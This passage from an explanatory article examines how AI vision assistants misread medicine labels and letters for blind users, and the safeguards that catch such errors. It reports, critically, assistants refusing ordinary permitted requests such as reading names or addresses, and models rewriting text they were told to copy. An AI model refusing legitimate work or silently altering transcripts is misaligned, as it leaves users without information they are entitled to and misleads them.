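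Other recent measurements also suggest that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Answer or Defer?*, a study of brain scans, cites audits of medical models whose average confidence in their wrong answers was between 82% and 97%. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), which used questions about whether an object was in a picture, stated confidence typically scored only 55% to 65% at separating right answers from wrong ones.

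Developers can train a model to report better-calibrated confidence, as in *VL-Calibration* (2026), which uses separate scores for visual perception and reasoning. But good calibration on average doesn't guarantee that the confidence depends on the reading. A model that is right 90% of the time could report 90% confidence in every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but those scores wouldn't help users find the wrong answers.

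*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this problem. When the researchers replaced a model's written description of a picture with a different one, the model's confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases. In a version trained with VL-Calibration, it barely changed in 82% to 90%. Confidence also didn't reliably fall after the models wrote phrases such as "let me recheck". The tests used mathematical problems with pictures, so they don't measure how often this happens with labels, but the results are a reason for designers to ask for more than a low average calibration error.

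Letting the model decline on its own isn't reliable either. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small models on images degraded to look foggy or underwater and concluded that developers have to calibrate the wording of the option to abstain. A developer who rewrites one line of an app's instructions may therefore need to measure the app's refusals again.

Methods for reducing errors can also make models decline to answer less often. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, studied a method that compares a model's predictions for the real picture and a distorted copy, then favours words that the real picture supports. Nine models using this method abstained three times in 21,816 answers about food photos. The researchers then developed a version that preserves the effect of an instruction to abstain. On photos from blind users, it did better than the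 original method for all nine models, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1, 10 or 100 times the reward for a right one.

### Guarantees from labelled examples

Another approach, selective prediction, doesn't require the model's confidence to be calibrated. The developer collects examples with known answers, scores each of the model's claims by how well the picture seems to support it, and finds a cut-off above which few claims are wrong. The system then makes only claims that score above the cut-off. Conformal methods choose the cut-off so that, with high probability, the error rate among those claims stays below a chosen limit.

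Meeting the guarantee can require a system to abstain often. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested claims that an object was or wasn't in a picture. To keep the error rate among accepted claims below 5%, the system had to abstain on more than 80% of them. The test was hard because the model was old and half of the claims were false, far more than a user would normally hear. A better scoring method can reduce abstentions considerably. In *IntroConformal* (2026), a different method cut them from 57% to 25% on one set of pictures, though with a looser limit on errors.

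Xu and colleagues also had the system recheck borderline claims against enlarged parts of the picture. Enlargement can raise the scores of false claims as well as true ones, so the old cut-off's guarantee no longer held. They restored it by choosing a new cut-off from examples that had gone through the same enlargement. In a test on captions in which about a fifth of the claims were false, the system could make 34% of the claims with an error rate below 10%, compared with 24% without the recheck. A developer who adds a zoom feature to a tested assistant should expect to test it again.

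Even a valid guarantee covers only the average, not each individual reading, as *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) points out. Suppose 90% of requests concern groceries and 3% of those answers are wrong, while the other 10% concern medicines and 23% are wrong. The overall error rate is 5%, so the product meets a 5% target while misreading nearly a quarter of the medicines. A designer can partly solve this by using separate examples and cut-offs for each kind of request. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, an older study of satellite and aerial images, supports this approach. It found that several thresholds worked better than Chow's single one when the probability estimates contained errors.

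The examples must also resemble the photos that users will take. A cut-off chosen from clean product pictures provides no guarantee for a blurred photo of a bottle in a dark bathroom.

### Requests that hide their stakes

An assistant may not know what the user intends to do with an answer. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, people often began with "What is this?" and asked about ingredients or instructions only later. Someone tidying a shelf could ask the same first question as someone about to take a tablet.

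Sometimes the user has no chance to say what they want. At the time of Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study, Be My AI described each photo before the user could ask anything, and six of the 11 participants considered this a serious limitation. In 38 of the 363 interactions from daily life, the user read or heard the description and asked nothing. Most of these users had what they wanted, but they had never told the app what that was.

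Letting users ask their question before taking the photo would help the assistant identify the purpose of the request. One participant, a lawyer, told the app his goal and found that it still considered the goal when he sent more pictures, which he called "a big time saver". The assistant should also reassess the request after each message, because a harmless opening question can lead to one about a dose. If the purpose is still unclear, the assistant can look for clues in the picture. For example, a photo of a pill bottle should probably count as high-stakes until the user says otherwise.

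That clue fails when the assistant misreads the picture. If it mistakes a tube of steroid cream for toothpaste, it gives the wrong name and also skips the check, since toothpaste is harmless. The two mistakes have the same cause, so they tend to occur together.

An assistant that misreads a medicine label may also mistake the medicine for something harmless and skip the check, which can greatly reduce the check's benefit. Suppose an assistant reads 1,000 medicine labels and gets 30 wrong, and the check stops half of the errors it is applied to. If the assistant recognises every item as a medicine, the check stops 15 errors. If it mistakes the medicine for something harmless in half of the 30 wrong readings, the check is applied to only 15 errors and stops seven or eight. It then catches about 25% of all the errors, even if the assistant correctly recognises nearly all of the 1,000 items as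 medicines.

A designer can reduce the problem by considering what else an item might be. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that a tin contains soup and a 10% chance that it contains a medicine. If a wrong reading loses the user 5 minutes for soup and 1,000 minutes for a medicine, the expected loss from a wrong reading is about 105 minutes, and a check is worthwhile once the chance of an error exceeds 1.9%. A small chance of a medicine is therefore enough to justify a check, but only if the assistant recognises the possibility. Evidence from outside the picture is safer. If the user asks "How many do I take?", the question alone should trigger a check, even if the assistant sees toothpaste.

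### Who sets the costs

No single threshold suits everyone, because the time it takes to find another reader differs from person to person. In the example with a loss of 1,000 minutes, finding one took 20. For a woman whose sighted husband is in the next room, it might take two, and she should ask him as soon as the chance of an error exceeds 0.2%. For a man who lives alone and has a headache at three in the morning, it might take 200, and he is better off with a checked reading until the chance of an error reaches nearly 40%.

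Horvitz gave LookOut default values but let users change them or set the thresholds directly. A similar arrangement would suit a vision assistant. The company is better placed to measure how often the product misreads a label and how many errors a check stops, while the user knows who else could help, how much a delay matters and whether anyone in the house has an allergy. Few people would want to enter what they know as numbers, but they could choose between quick and careful reading or ask for a check on every medicine.

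Leaving the decision entirely to the company has another drawback, because the company and the user face different risks. A harmful answer may lead to a lawsuit or bad publicity, while a refusal does the company little harm but may leave the user without the information. The company is therefore tempted to refuse too often, or to answer too readily if it wants people to use its product more.

Some people object that extra checks are paternalistic. Sighted adults can read a medicine label carelessly without anyone making them confirm it, so blind adults shouldn't have to prove that they are being careful. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues argue that developers' safety decisions can create "artificial barriers" to information that blind people may have no other private way to get. Refusals in their study were also inconsistent. VisionPal read one man a whole letter about his salary but refused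 to read names or addresses for others. A refusal may force someone to show a bank statement to a neighbour, and they lose privacy even if the neighbour reads it correctly.

The objection is strong against refusals and checks that nobody can turn off, but weaker against telling people how reliable a reading is. A sighted person can see that a label is smudged and decide whether to risk relying on it. A blind person who hears "5 milligrams" with no warning doesn't get that choice, so telling them the number is blurred gives them more control. Participants in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues wanted both more control over the assistant and ways to verify important answers, which suggests that the two aims are compatible.

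A reasonable policy would be for the assistant to check serious requests by default, always say what it couldn't read, and let adults skip the check when the risk is their own. The case for a compulsory check is stronger when someone else could be harmed, as when a blind father measures medicine for his baby. But the check has to be able to catch an error. Asking him to confirm a number he can't see would take up his time without protecting the baby.

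## Checking the photo and the reading

An assistant can run many useful checks before it answers, and these don't depend on what the user can see or remember. It can help the user take the photo, reject an unreadable one, and compare its reading with the text in the image, a list of real medicines or a second reading. Sometimes it can scan a barcode or a pharmacy's electronic label instead of reading the printed label. Each check misses some errors, and a few checks introduce new ones.

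### Guidance while aiming the camera

Framing is easiest to correct while the user is still pointing the phone at the label. Seeing AI beeps to help users bring an object or barcode into view. When Garg and colleagues asked about this feature in their survey, 14 people made positive comments and 27 made negative or mixed ones. Some found the beeps inaccurate, and others couldn't make the small adjustments needed while keeping their hand steady. The beeps could also lead users to fit a whole package into the picture when they wanted only a small part of it, leaving fewer pixels for the small print.

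Be My AI comments on the photo after the user has taken it, for instance by suggesting another picture. Of the 47 people who commented on this feedback, 26 found it helpful. Others complained that it identified a problem without explaining how to solve it. One respondent said "you have to tell someone how to fix it". The solution depends on whether the cause is blur, darkness or glare, and only six respondents felt very or extremely confident that they would know what was wrong. A more useful message would be "Move the phone back a little, because the right edge of the label is missing."

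Spoken directions can help the user centre the object before taking the photo. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) describes a prototype for blind people who sell online. It checks the object's position ten times a second and announces where the object is in a three-by-three grid. Four blind or low-vision people got the object closer to the centre with the prototype (46 pixels off) than with Seeing AI (123) or an ordinary tablet camera (127), but four people are too few to show how well this result would hold up. Speech is too slow for the last small movements, so *AIDEN* (2025), an assistant for finding objects, switches from spoken directions to continuous sound and vibration once the object is near the centre.

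A centred photo can still be blurred or show the wrong side of the box, so guidance on position prevents only some reading errors. The guidance also adds time to an already slow process. Nearly half of Garg's respondents said they usually needed two to four minutes to get the information they wanted, and most took two or three photos.

### Rejecting bad photos

A quality gate rejects a photo that is too poor to read and prompts the user to take another. It can prevent errors like misreading the can of beans as strawberries, but a strict gate also rejects readable photos. A user whose photos have been rejected four times may well switch to an app without a gate.

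Jayaraman (2026), in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, measured this trade-off in November. The study concerns an app that reads a photographed prescription and suggests medicine reminders. Everything runs on the phone, so the photo never goes to a company. The app works in five stages:

1. OCR software turns the photo into text and gives the whole page a confidence score.
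2. A quality gate rejects the photo if the score is below 0.87.
3. A small language model picks out each medicine's name, dose, frequency and duration from the text.
4. Fixed rules remove or change details that the text doesn't support.
5. The app shows each remaining medicine as a card, which does nothing until the user approves it.

Jayaraman ranked the app's possible failures from worst to least bad: naming a medicine that isn't on the prescription, getting a detail wrong for one that is, leaving a medicine out, and proposing nothing without explaining why. The app is designed to "fail toward omission" because a user with a missing card still has the paper prescription, while a wrong card may become a reminder.

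Jayaraman acknowledges that the ranking is a design choice, and parts of it are open to question. A wrong frequency can be as deadly as a wrong name, as with methotrexate taken daily instead of weekly. The argument for omission also depends on the user being able to read the prescription. A blind user who hears two medicines may not know that it lists a third. Leaving out a line is still usually better than inventing one, but only if the app also reports that there was a line it couldn't read.

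The gate performed poorly in a test of 49 photos. It accepted 36, but the medicine's name was unreadable in the OCR text of 15 of these. It also rejected six photos that were good enough. The score averaged confidence over every character on the page, so a clearly printed clinic address could raise it enough for a photo with a garbled medicine line to pass.

Jayaraman also tried a simpler test, which accepts a photo if the software finds at least one line that looks like a prescription. It would have accepted 34 photos, seven of them unreadable, and would not have rejected any good ones. Jayaraman devised this test after examining the photos, so it may do less well on new ones. Even so, it makes sense for a photo check to examine the part the user needs, such as the expiry date, rather than accept a picture because the brand name is sharp.

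### Copying the text before interpreting it

An assistant can first copy the text exactly and then answer the question from the copy. This makes the model less likely to mix the label's wording with information about the medicine from its training. Later checks can also use software to search the copy for a dose or a deadline. The extra step may take several seconds on a long letter.

The model may still correct the text as it copies. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, created 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters, and asked 15 systems to extract the text. On English pages with scrambled words, traditional OCR software made errors but never turned a scrambled word back into the original. When olmOCR-2-7B, a vision-language model trained specifically to read documents, made errors on those words, 59% of the errors restored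 the original word. Altered words could also cause errors nearby, and one model's error rate on the unaltered words rose to 7.3 times its normal level.

Models differed greatly, and Gemini 3 Flash didn't restore any of the scrambled words. But a designer can't assume that telling a model to copy the text will be enough. In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) told 15 models to return only the text inside a red outline. Each of the 781 computer-generated pictures contained a misspelt word in a scene that suggested the normal spelling, such as "ieopard" beside a leopard. Even when the print was clear, the models replaced the misspelt word with the normal one in 8% to 59% of the pictures.

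Both models rewrote fewer words when the picture was cropped to the outlined text. GPT-5.2 rewrote 30% of the words with the whole picture and 6% with only the crop. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 12% to 4%. Cheng and colleagues chose pictures that would provoke this error, so the percentages don't measure how often it happens with ordinary labels. But the drop suggests that an assistant should zoom in on the relevant line before copying it. The assistant should also keep the full picture, because a crop can lose information such as which of two medicines a dose belongs to.

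Another option is to let traditional OCR produce the transcript and use the language model only to interpret it, as the first version of Jayaraman's app did. Traditional OCR is less likely to invent a plausible word, but it reads handwriting poorly. Lee and colleagues mention legal documents and medical records as texts that may need literal copying.

### Tracing names and numbers to the text

Grounding means keeping only the statements the assistant can trace to text or features in the image. Jayaraman's app does this with a few fixed rules. One removes clinic names, form words and advice that the model has mistaken for medicines. Another removes "ZolvaX", an example name from the model's instructions that the model sometimes repeated. A third keeps a medicine only if its name appears in the OCR text, on a line that also has a dose or a word such as "tablet". Another replaces the model's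 frequency and duration with values it finds near the name.

Jayaraman ran the same 49 stored photos through different versions of the app. The photos showed 15 prescriptions and 76 medicines, counting a medicine once for each photo it appeared in.

| Version | Correct medicines found, out of 76 | Names not on the prescription | Right name, wrong frequency or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without gate or rules | 6 | 45 | 2 |
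| Original, with gate and rules | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Larger language model, with gate and rules | 28 | 3 | 5 |
| Rebuilt app, with gate and rules | 51 | 0 | 3 |
| Rebuilt app, with rules but no gate | 72 | 0 | 6 |

Jayaraman calls a name that isn't on the prescription an "unsafe output". With the gate and the rules, unsafe outputs fell from 45 to 1, and the app lost no correct medicine. That is a good result for simple rules that take almost no computing time. The gate may explain part of the drop, since the version without rules had no gate either. The original model had also found only six medicines, so the rules had little to remove by mistake.

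The rule for names did more harm as the reading improved. In one later test, the model correctly wrote "Nitrofurantoin", but the OCR text had "Nitrofurantonin", so the rule removed the name. A looser rule that allowed up to two wrong letters in a long name kept it. With a different model, the looser rule also let through the garbled name "CETI R121 NE". It would also accept "prednisone" in the text as evidence for "prednisolone", a different steroid.

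The rule for numbers did more harm. It searched within 50 characters of the medicine's name, which on a short line could reach the next medicine. One prescription had metformin twice a day and atorvastatin once a day. The model read both correctly, but the rule then changed atorvastatin to twice a day. Across three versions of the app, this rule caused seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named medicines. With the larger language model, it corrected five details and made five others wrong. Jayaraman later restricted the search to each medicine's own line, which reduced the dosing errors in the rebuilt app from 12 to 3.

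Even a well-designed grounding rule only compares the answer with the OCR text, so it can catch an invented dose but usually misses one that the OCR misread. If the OCR reads 2.5 mg as 25 mg, for example, the rule finds "25" in the text and accepts it.

### What the rebuilt app gained

The original app found none of the 45 handwritten medicines, partly because of a programming mistake. The app cut out each line as an upright rectangle. When the handwriting sloped, the rectangle was mostly empty paper, and the OCR software read some of these lines as blank. The rebuilt version tilts the rectangle to follow the line. A vision-language model then rereads each prescription line from the picture and extracts the medicines.

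The share of medicines the app found (its recall) rose from 8% to 67%. It found all 31 typed medicines and 20 of the 45 handwritten ones, and every name it gave was on the prescription. Jayaraman reports no unsafe output, but that term covers only the names. Three of the 51 medicines the app found had a wrong frequency or duration, which could harm a patient.

The rebuilt app missed 25 of the 76 handwritten medicines, 21 of them because the quality gate had rejected photos in which they were readable. Without the gate, the app would have found 72 medicines, still with no wrong names. The gate prevented three dosing errors, but it also kept the app from correctly naming 21 medicines. Jayaraman kept it in case garbled text led to wrong medicines, though none did in this test.

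The rebuilt app typically took 61 seconds per photo, compared with about 12 for the original, mostly because it reread the lines. If the phone locked while the app was working, a single line could take 55 to 217 seconds instead of 8 to 13. A minute is a long wait for the name of a soup, but it is reasonable for a new prescription that someone will follow for months.

None of these figures predicts how the app would do on real prescriptions. Jayaraman invented the 15 prescriptions, wrote the handwritten ones, took the photos with one phone and scored the results. Several improvements were tested on the same photos that had exposed the failures they were meant to fix. The photos also had a plain background, so they were probably easier to read than many that blind people take. The study is better evidence of how safeguards interfere with each other than of how accurate any of them is.

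### Matching names against a register

A drug register lists the medicines on sale in a country. Jayaraman's original app once suggested "ACEC2OFENAC", a garbled form of the painkiller aceclofenac. Checking the name against a register would have shown that no such medicine exists.

Abdullah and Mamun (2026), in *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions*, tested this approach on handwritten prescriptions from Bangladesh. Their app, designed for doctors in rural clinics, can answer only with one of 27,880 registered brands. It accepts a match if its confidence level is high enough, displays "Is this X?" if the level is lower, and otherwise leaves the line for the doctor to read.

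The test prescriptions contained 121 readable medicine lines, and 32 of them (26%) had a name that wasn't in the register. Some were abbreviations or misspellings, others brands missing from the official lists. On the remaining 89 lines, the app accepted the right ingredient 36% of the time and a wrong one twice. That 36% is low for handwriting that a doctor can check at a glance, and a blind user would need another reader for most of the lines.

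In one error, the app accepted a syrup called Napa, a common brand of paracetamol, as a morphine solution. A register can't prevent this, because both products are real, and it may even make such an error harder to notice. Without a register, the user might have heard gibberish and known that something was wrong, but an app that must choose a registered brand would give the name of a real medicine instead. In a separate test on single words, the app accepted a wrong ingredient for 7.6% of names that had appeared in its training data, compared with 1.8% of names that hadn't.

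Users can check a medicine's strength against a register, as well as its name. Warfarin tablets in the United States come in nine strengths from 1 mg to 10 mg, so a reading of 25 mg must be wrong. But 1 mg and 10 mg tablets both exist, so this check would not catch the tenfold error in the earlier warfarin example.

### A second photo or a second model

A second photo helps when the first one was flawed. Tilting the box moves the reflection, and holding the camera steadier reduces blur. The main drawback is the time it takes the user, though an assistant that uses live video could compare several frames by itself. A second photo helps much less with errors that a model makes consistently, such as ChatGPT's misreading of "NF 06".

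Comparing two models' readings takes the user little extra effort. In *Consensus Entropy*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue that text usually has one correct reading, so models that read it correctly agree, while models that misread it can make many different errors. Their system accepted readings on which several models agreed and sent the rest, only 7.3% of the images, to a stronger model.

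Comparing two models' readings works best if the models make unrelated mistakes. Suppose each model misreads 4% of labels. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 0.16% of labels, or one in 625. But if the second model repeated half of the first model's errors, they would agree on a wrong reading for 2% of labels, or one in 50, and the comparison would catch only the other half of the first model's errors.

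Two models can share an error for several reasons. They may receive the same photo, and if a decimal point isn't visible in it, neither can recover it. They have probably learned from much of the same text, so both tend to fill a gap with the same likely word. They may also be closely related, like the models that Be My AI and Seeing AI used at the time of Garg's study. For a user who compared those two apps then, agreement between them may have been only weak evidence that a reading was correct.

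Choosing the two best models doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5% right.

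Those studies mostly used text questions, but Cheng and colleagues found the same problem with pictures of words. Three models gave exactly the same reading for 474 of the 781 pictures, and 18 of those readings were wrong. This error rate of 3.8% was lower than the roughly 12% for the best of the three models alone, but requiring agreement left the other 307 pictures without an answer. Requiring a fourth model to agree as well raised the error rate among accepted readings to 5.8%, because it matched all 18 wrong readings but differed on 165 of the correct ones.

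How well agreement between models indicates accuracy depends on how hard and how misleading the images are. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four models on naming the direction of each symbol on eye charts. How often a model agreed with the majority matched its accuracy almost exactly. But on a chart where every symbol pointed right, the models' shared tendency to answer "right" made them look accurate whether or not they could read the symbols.

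Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed hard science questions that GPT-4.1 had answered 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Reading a label is much easier than answering these questions, so the figure doesn't apply to labels, but a confident misreading can repeat in the same way. An assistant should treat disagreement between readings as a good reason to stop, but take only modest reassurance if they agree.

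### Barcodes and drug codes

An independent source provides evidence about an item without relying on the model's reading. The most common is a barcode. The app decodes the bars into a number and looks up the product in a database, so it doesn't need to read the name or strength.

The last digit of an ordinary retail barcode protects against misreading. The software multiplies the digits by 1 and 3 alternately and adds up the results, and the total must be a multiple of ten. If the scanner mistakes a 3 for an 8, the total changes by 5 or 15, so the check fails and the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one. The same happens with any other single wrong digit.

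Finding the barcode can be difficult. One of Garg's respondents compared it to "a game of hot and cold". The database may not include the product, or it may list the ingredients of an older recipe, which could be dangerous for someone with an allergy. If the lookup fails, the assistant should tell the user before it reads the package instead, because that answer is much less reliable.

Some medicines don't come with a code to scan. In the European Union, most prescription packs have a square code that includes the product, expiry date and batch number, so an app that can decode it can get the date without reading the faint print on the packet. American pharmacies often count tablets into a plain bottle that doesn't have the manufacturer's barcode. The label may still include the National Drug Code, a number that identifies the medicine and its strength, and anyone can look it up in DailyMed,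 a free US government database. But the printed number has no check digit to help catch a misreading, so if the assistant gets one digit wrong when reading it from a photo, the search could lead to another product.

For some over-the-counter medicines, Seeing AI can read out detailed label information, including the dosing instructions, when a user scans the barcode. This avoids the problem of small print on a curved bottle, but it works only for products from Haleon, the company behind Advil, Centrum and Tums.

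A barcode also can't provide the instructions that a doctor gave to a particular patient, such as to take half a tablet.

### Talking labels from the pharmacy

A pharmacy's talking label can include those personal instructions. ScripTalk, the best-known system in the United States, uses a label with a radio chip on which the pharmacist stores the medicine's name, the dosage instructions and other prescription details. The patient puts the bottle on a small reader or holds it against a phone to hear the information. *Accessible Prescription Information and Medication Management*, an older guide from the American Foundation for the Blind, also describes a label that needs no separate reader. The pharmacist attaches a small device to the bottle, and the patient presses a button to hear it.

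Many national pharmacy chains and veterans' hospitals offer ScripTalk for free. According to AFB, small pharmacies were less likely to have the equipment, and patients may have to change pharmacy or order by post. The labels also don't help with medicines that didn't come from a pharmacy offering them. Some of Garg's respondents had turned to ScripTalk because they didn't trust AI with their medicines, which seems sensible where it is available.

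A talking label describes the prescription, not the tablets in the bottle. If a relative tips the last few tablets from one bottle into another, the chip still announces the original medicine, and a barcode would have the same problem. The label also goes out of date if the doctor changes the dose by phone, and it repeats any mistake the pharmacist made when entering the prescription.

A camera could catch some of these errors by reading the code on a loose tablet. It might misread the code, but a misreading would rarely match the chip. If the chip lists warfarin and the tablet's code belongs to another medicine, the assistant doesn't need to know which is correct to tell the user not to take the tablet yet.

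### Electronic leaflets and digital letters

An electronic leaflet contains the manufacturer's official text, including warnings and inactive ingredients that may be almost unreadable on the folded paper version. DailyMed provides this text for medicines sold in the United States, and the European Medicines Agency piloted leaflets in a common electronic format in 2023 and 2024.

If the assistant mistakes hydralazine for hydroxyzine, it will retrieve the hydroxyzine leaflet, and the leaflet's accurate text will make the wrong identification more convincing. Scanning the barcode is a much safer way to find the right leaflet than reading the name from a photo. Leaflets also give the standard dose, so they can't replace the pharmacist's label.

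For letters, the best independent source is often the digital original. If Maria's court has put her eviction notice online, her screen reader can read the text directly, with no risk of an AI assistant misreading 13 March as 18 March. Banks, benefits offices and employers also send many letters by e-mail or post them in an online account. The user should look up the website rather than follow a link in the letter, because a link in a fraudulent letter can lead to a page that repeats its false claims.

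Many letters still exist only on paper, and a digital version isn't always accessible, as with the tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader. A PDF may also be just a scan of the printed page, with no text for a screen reader to speak. OCR software or a model then has to read the image, with the same risk of error as when reading a photograph.

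## Telling the user what was read

Some wrong readings will get past every automatic check, and then only the user can catch them. Whether she does depends partly on how the assistant presents the reading. "This is your blood pressure medicine" gives her almost nothing to compare with what she already knows. If the assistant instead reads out the label's wording, including the patient's name, the medicine, the strength and the instructions, she might notice a detail that sounds wrong.

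### How users catch errors now

Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, tested how well people catch mistakes when an app gives them only an item's name. They sent a phone and 15 packaged groceries to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people. Participants scanned each item in two rounds, and each time said whether they thought the app had named it correctly and how certain they were. The app was right 76% of the time, and participants caught 49% of its errors on average.

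Participants felt certain or very certain in 90% of the cases where they accepted a correct name and in 84% of the cases where they accepted a wrong one, so their certainty was a poor guide to whether the name was right. With practice they decided faster but did not catch more errors. They caught 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference small enough to be chance. Even so, eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

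Some errors were obvious by touch. Chicken broth moves more freely in its container than diced tomatoes do, but Coke and Diet Coke feel the same. When the app called two cans of sparkling water apricot, one woman noticed the mistake only because she knew one of them was mango.

These participants knew which 15 items they had and were looking for errors, advantages that people lack in ordinary use. But the researchers deliberately included similar items, and an assistant that reads out a whole label gives more clues than a bare name does. Because the study had only 12 participants, "about half" is only a rough estimate.

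Alharbi and colleagues asked their 26 interviewees how they check an assistant in daily life. One could tell beans from corn by shaking the can. Another knew from the feel of the fabric that a shirt the app called light blue was the lavender one. People who had used text-reading apps for years corrected common errors, such as "dot corn" for "dot com", without thinking.

Errors in numbers are harder to catch. Seeing AI gave one participant October 1st as the due date for some paperwork, but the date was printed as "10/01" and meant 10 January. Another participant asked Be My AI for the extension number of an office phone, dialled it and reached the school counsellor. Dialling was a good check because the result didn't depend on the photo or the model.

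The same participant also doubted a correct answer. Be My AI had described a vending machine in a staff room, which seemed unlikely because the participant had never come across one in a staff room. A colleague confirmed it was there. Comparing apps didn't always resolve the doubt either. For one person, one app identified an object as a clock and another identified it as a hat, and neither answer seemed more believable.

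Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found that people checked some kinds of answer more than others. They confirmed where something was by walking over and touching it. One woman checked colours by asking several times to see whether the answer stayed the same. Participants checked text less often and generally accepted a reading that fitted their expectations, except for serious matters such as medicine labels and medical reports. One participant assumed that "the app would not invent information" about a package.

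This habit is risky, given how often VisionPal misread text in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues. People who rely on their expectations also catch only large errors. A woman who heard that her bag of salad had expired in February 2024 knew it couldn't be that old, but she might well have accepted a date that was wrong by a week.

### What to include in a read-back

In a read-back, the assistant states exactly what it has read before interpreting the text or acting on it. Hospitals use read-backs for phone orders. The nurse repeats the order, and the doctor, who knows what she meant, corrects any mistake. A blind person with a new medicine doesn't know what the label says, so the read-back should include details she does know, such as her own name, her doctor's name and the date she collected the medicine. If the label has her husband's name, she has picked up the wrong bottle.

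The assistant should read out the exact words before giving any summary. If Seeing AI had read out "ten, slash, zero one", the participant with the paperwork might have realised that the date could mean 10 January. The assistant can also add that the figures have two possible meanings.

The assistant should give the most important details first, in the same order every time. For a medicine, this could be patient, medicine name, strength, instructions, warnings and expiry date. A regular user will then notice if the strength doesn't follow the name. It should also mention any detail it couldn't find, because otherwise a listener can't tell a label without warnings from a reading that skipped them.

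The assistant should say each important number as a whole and then digit by digit, with its unit, as in "fifteen milligrams, one five". "Fifteen" is easy to mistake for "fifty", especially at the high speeds that many screen-reader users prefer. "Milligrams" and "micrograms" also sound alike, and a milligram is a thousand micrograms. Reading out the digits prevents mishearing but can't correct a misreading, so if the model has read 2.5 as 25, the user will still hear the wrong strength.

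When an assistant can't read some of the text, it needs to say which part. "The strength is blurred" is much more useful than "some of the text may be unclear". One of Alharbi's participants wanted the app to mark where in a document it was unsure. The same person found that Seeing AI read the words beside a checkbox without mentioning the box, and skipped the blank spaces on a form. Someone who hears only the words may not realise that the form requires an answer.

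The assistant should also separate the words on the label from what it has inferred. "The label says to take one tablet at night" is a reading, while "people usually take this for high blood pressure" is general knowledge. *Beyond Alternative Text* (Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer, 2026) describes a prototype for scientific documents that asks a model to distinguish values stated in a paper from values it has estimated from a graph. The software checks the format of the model's records but doesn't compare the values with the paper, so the model could still present an estimate as a stated value. A vision assistant should say "the label says" only when a grounding check has found the words in the transcript.

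Users also need a "Repeat" command that replays the saved reading, and a separate command that makes the assistant read the photo again. If one command did both, a user who had missed a word might hear a different medicine strength the second time and think she had misheard the first.

A braille display, which raises and lowers small pins to form a line of braille, lets her go over the text at her own pace. Hydralazine and hydroxyzine are easier to tell apart letter by letter than in rapid speech, and a decimal point has its own place in the line. KNFB Reader, an app that some of Alharbi's participants used, could already turn printed text into braille. But many blind people don't read braille, and the displays are expensive, so the spoken version has to be clear on its own.

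### One bottle and one letter

Suppose a blind man called Thomas photographs a bottle with this invented label:

> Thomas Reed. Warfarin 2.5 mg tablets. Take half a tablet once a day at 6 pm. Do not take with aspirin unless your doctor tells you to. Use by June 2027.

The label curves, so the end of the warning and the date are out of view. A bad read-back might be:

> This is a prescription bottle of warfarin, a blood thinner that helps prevent clots. People usually take it at the same time each day, but it's important to follow your doctor's instructions.

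None of this is false, but Thomas could easily conclude that he should take one tablet a day, which is twice his dose. He also has no idea that part of the label is missing. A good read-back would be:

> This pharmacy label is partly out of view. The name on it is Thomas Reed. The medicine is warfarin, and the strength is 2.5 milligrams, two point five. The instructions are "Take half a tablet once a day at 6 pm." The warning starts "Do not take with", and the rest is out of view. I did not find a use-by date. To get the rest, you can turn the bottle to the left and take another photo.

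The good version is only 17 words longer, and it gives Thomas his dose and tells him what is missing.

Maria's eviction notice needs similar treatment. A bad read-back would be:

> This is a letter from a court about your rent. Your landlord says you owe $1,850. It's important to respond soon, so you may want to contact the court.

Maria would probably phone the court, which the notice says does not count as an answer. A good read-back would give her the sentences that determine what she has to do:

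> This is page 1 of 2 of a court notice. Page 2 is not in the photo. The notice is addressed to Maria Lopez, 14 Hill Street, Apartment 3B, B as in Bravo. The subject is "Your landlord has asked this court to evict you for $1,850 in unpaid rent", one eight five zero. The deadline is in the sentence "You must file a written answer with the court by 13 March", one three March. The conditions are "A phone call does not count as an answer" and "If you file nothing by that date, the court may order you to leave without a hearing, unless you have paid the full amount."

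If the assistant misread the date as 18 March, this version would state the wrong date just as clearly. But Maria would know that the answer depends on that date, and she could phone the court to confirm it. With the bad version, she wouldn't know there was a date to check.

### Details lost in long answers

Assistants often say far more than the user asked for. In the daily-life part of the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, a typical conversation contained about ten words from the user and 160 from Be My AI. In the laboratory, the figures were 20 and 242. At an ordinary speaking rate, 160 words take about a minute, and a medicine's strength in the middle takes only a second or two. The study is probably the University of Maryland research that Mirchandani reported in October.

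On a screen, a sighted reader can skip to the number they need, but someone listening has to wait for it and remember it. Long answers may also seem more reliable than they are. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may take length, specific detail and a human-sounding style as signs that an answer is trustworthy.

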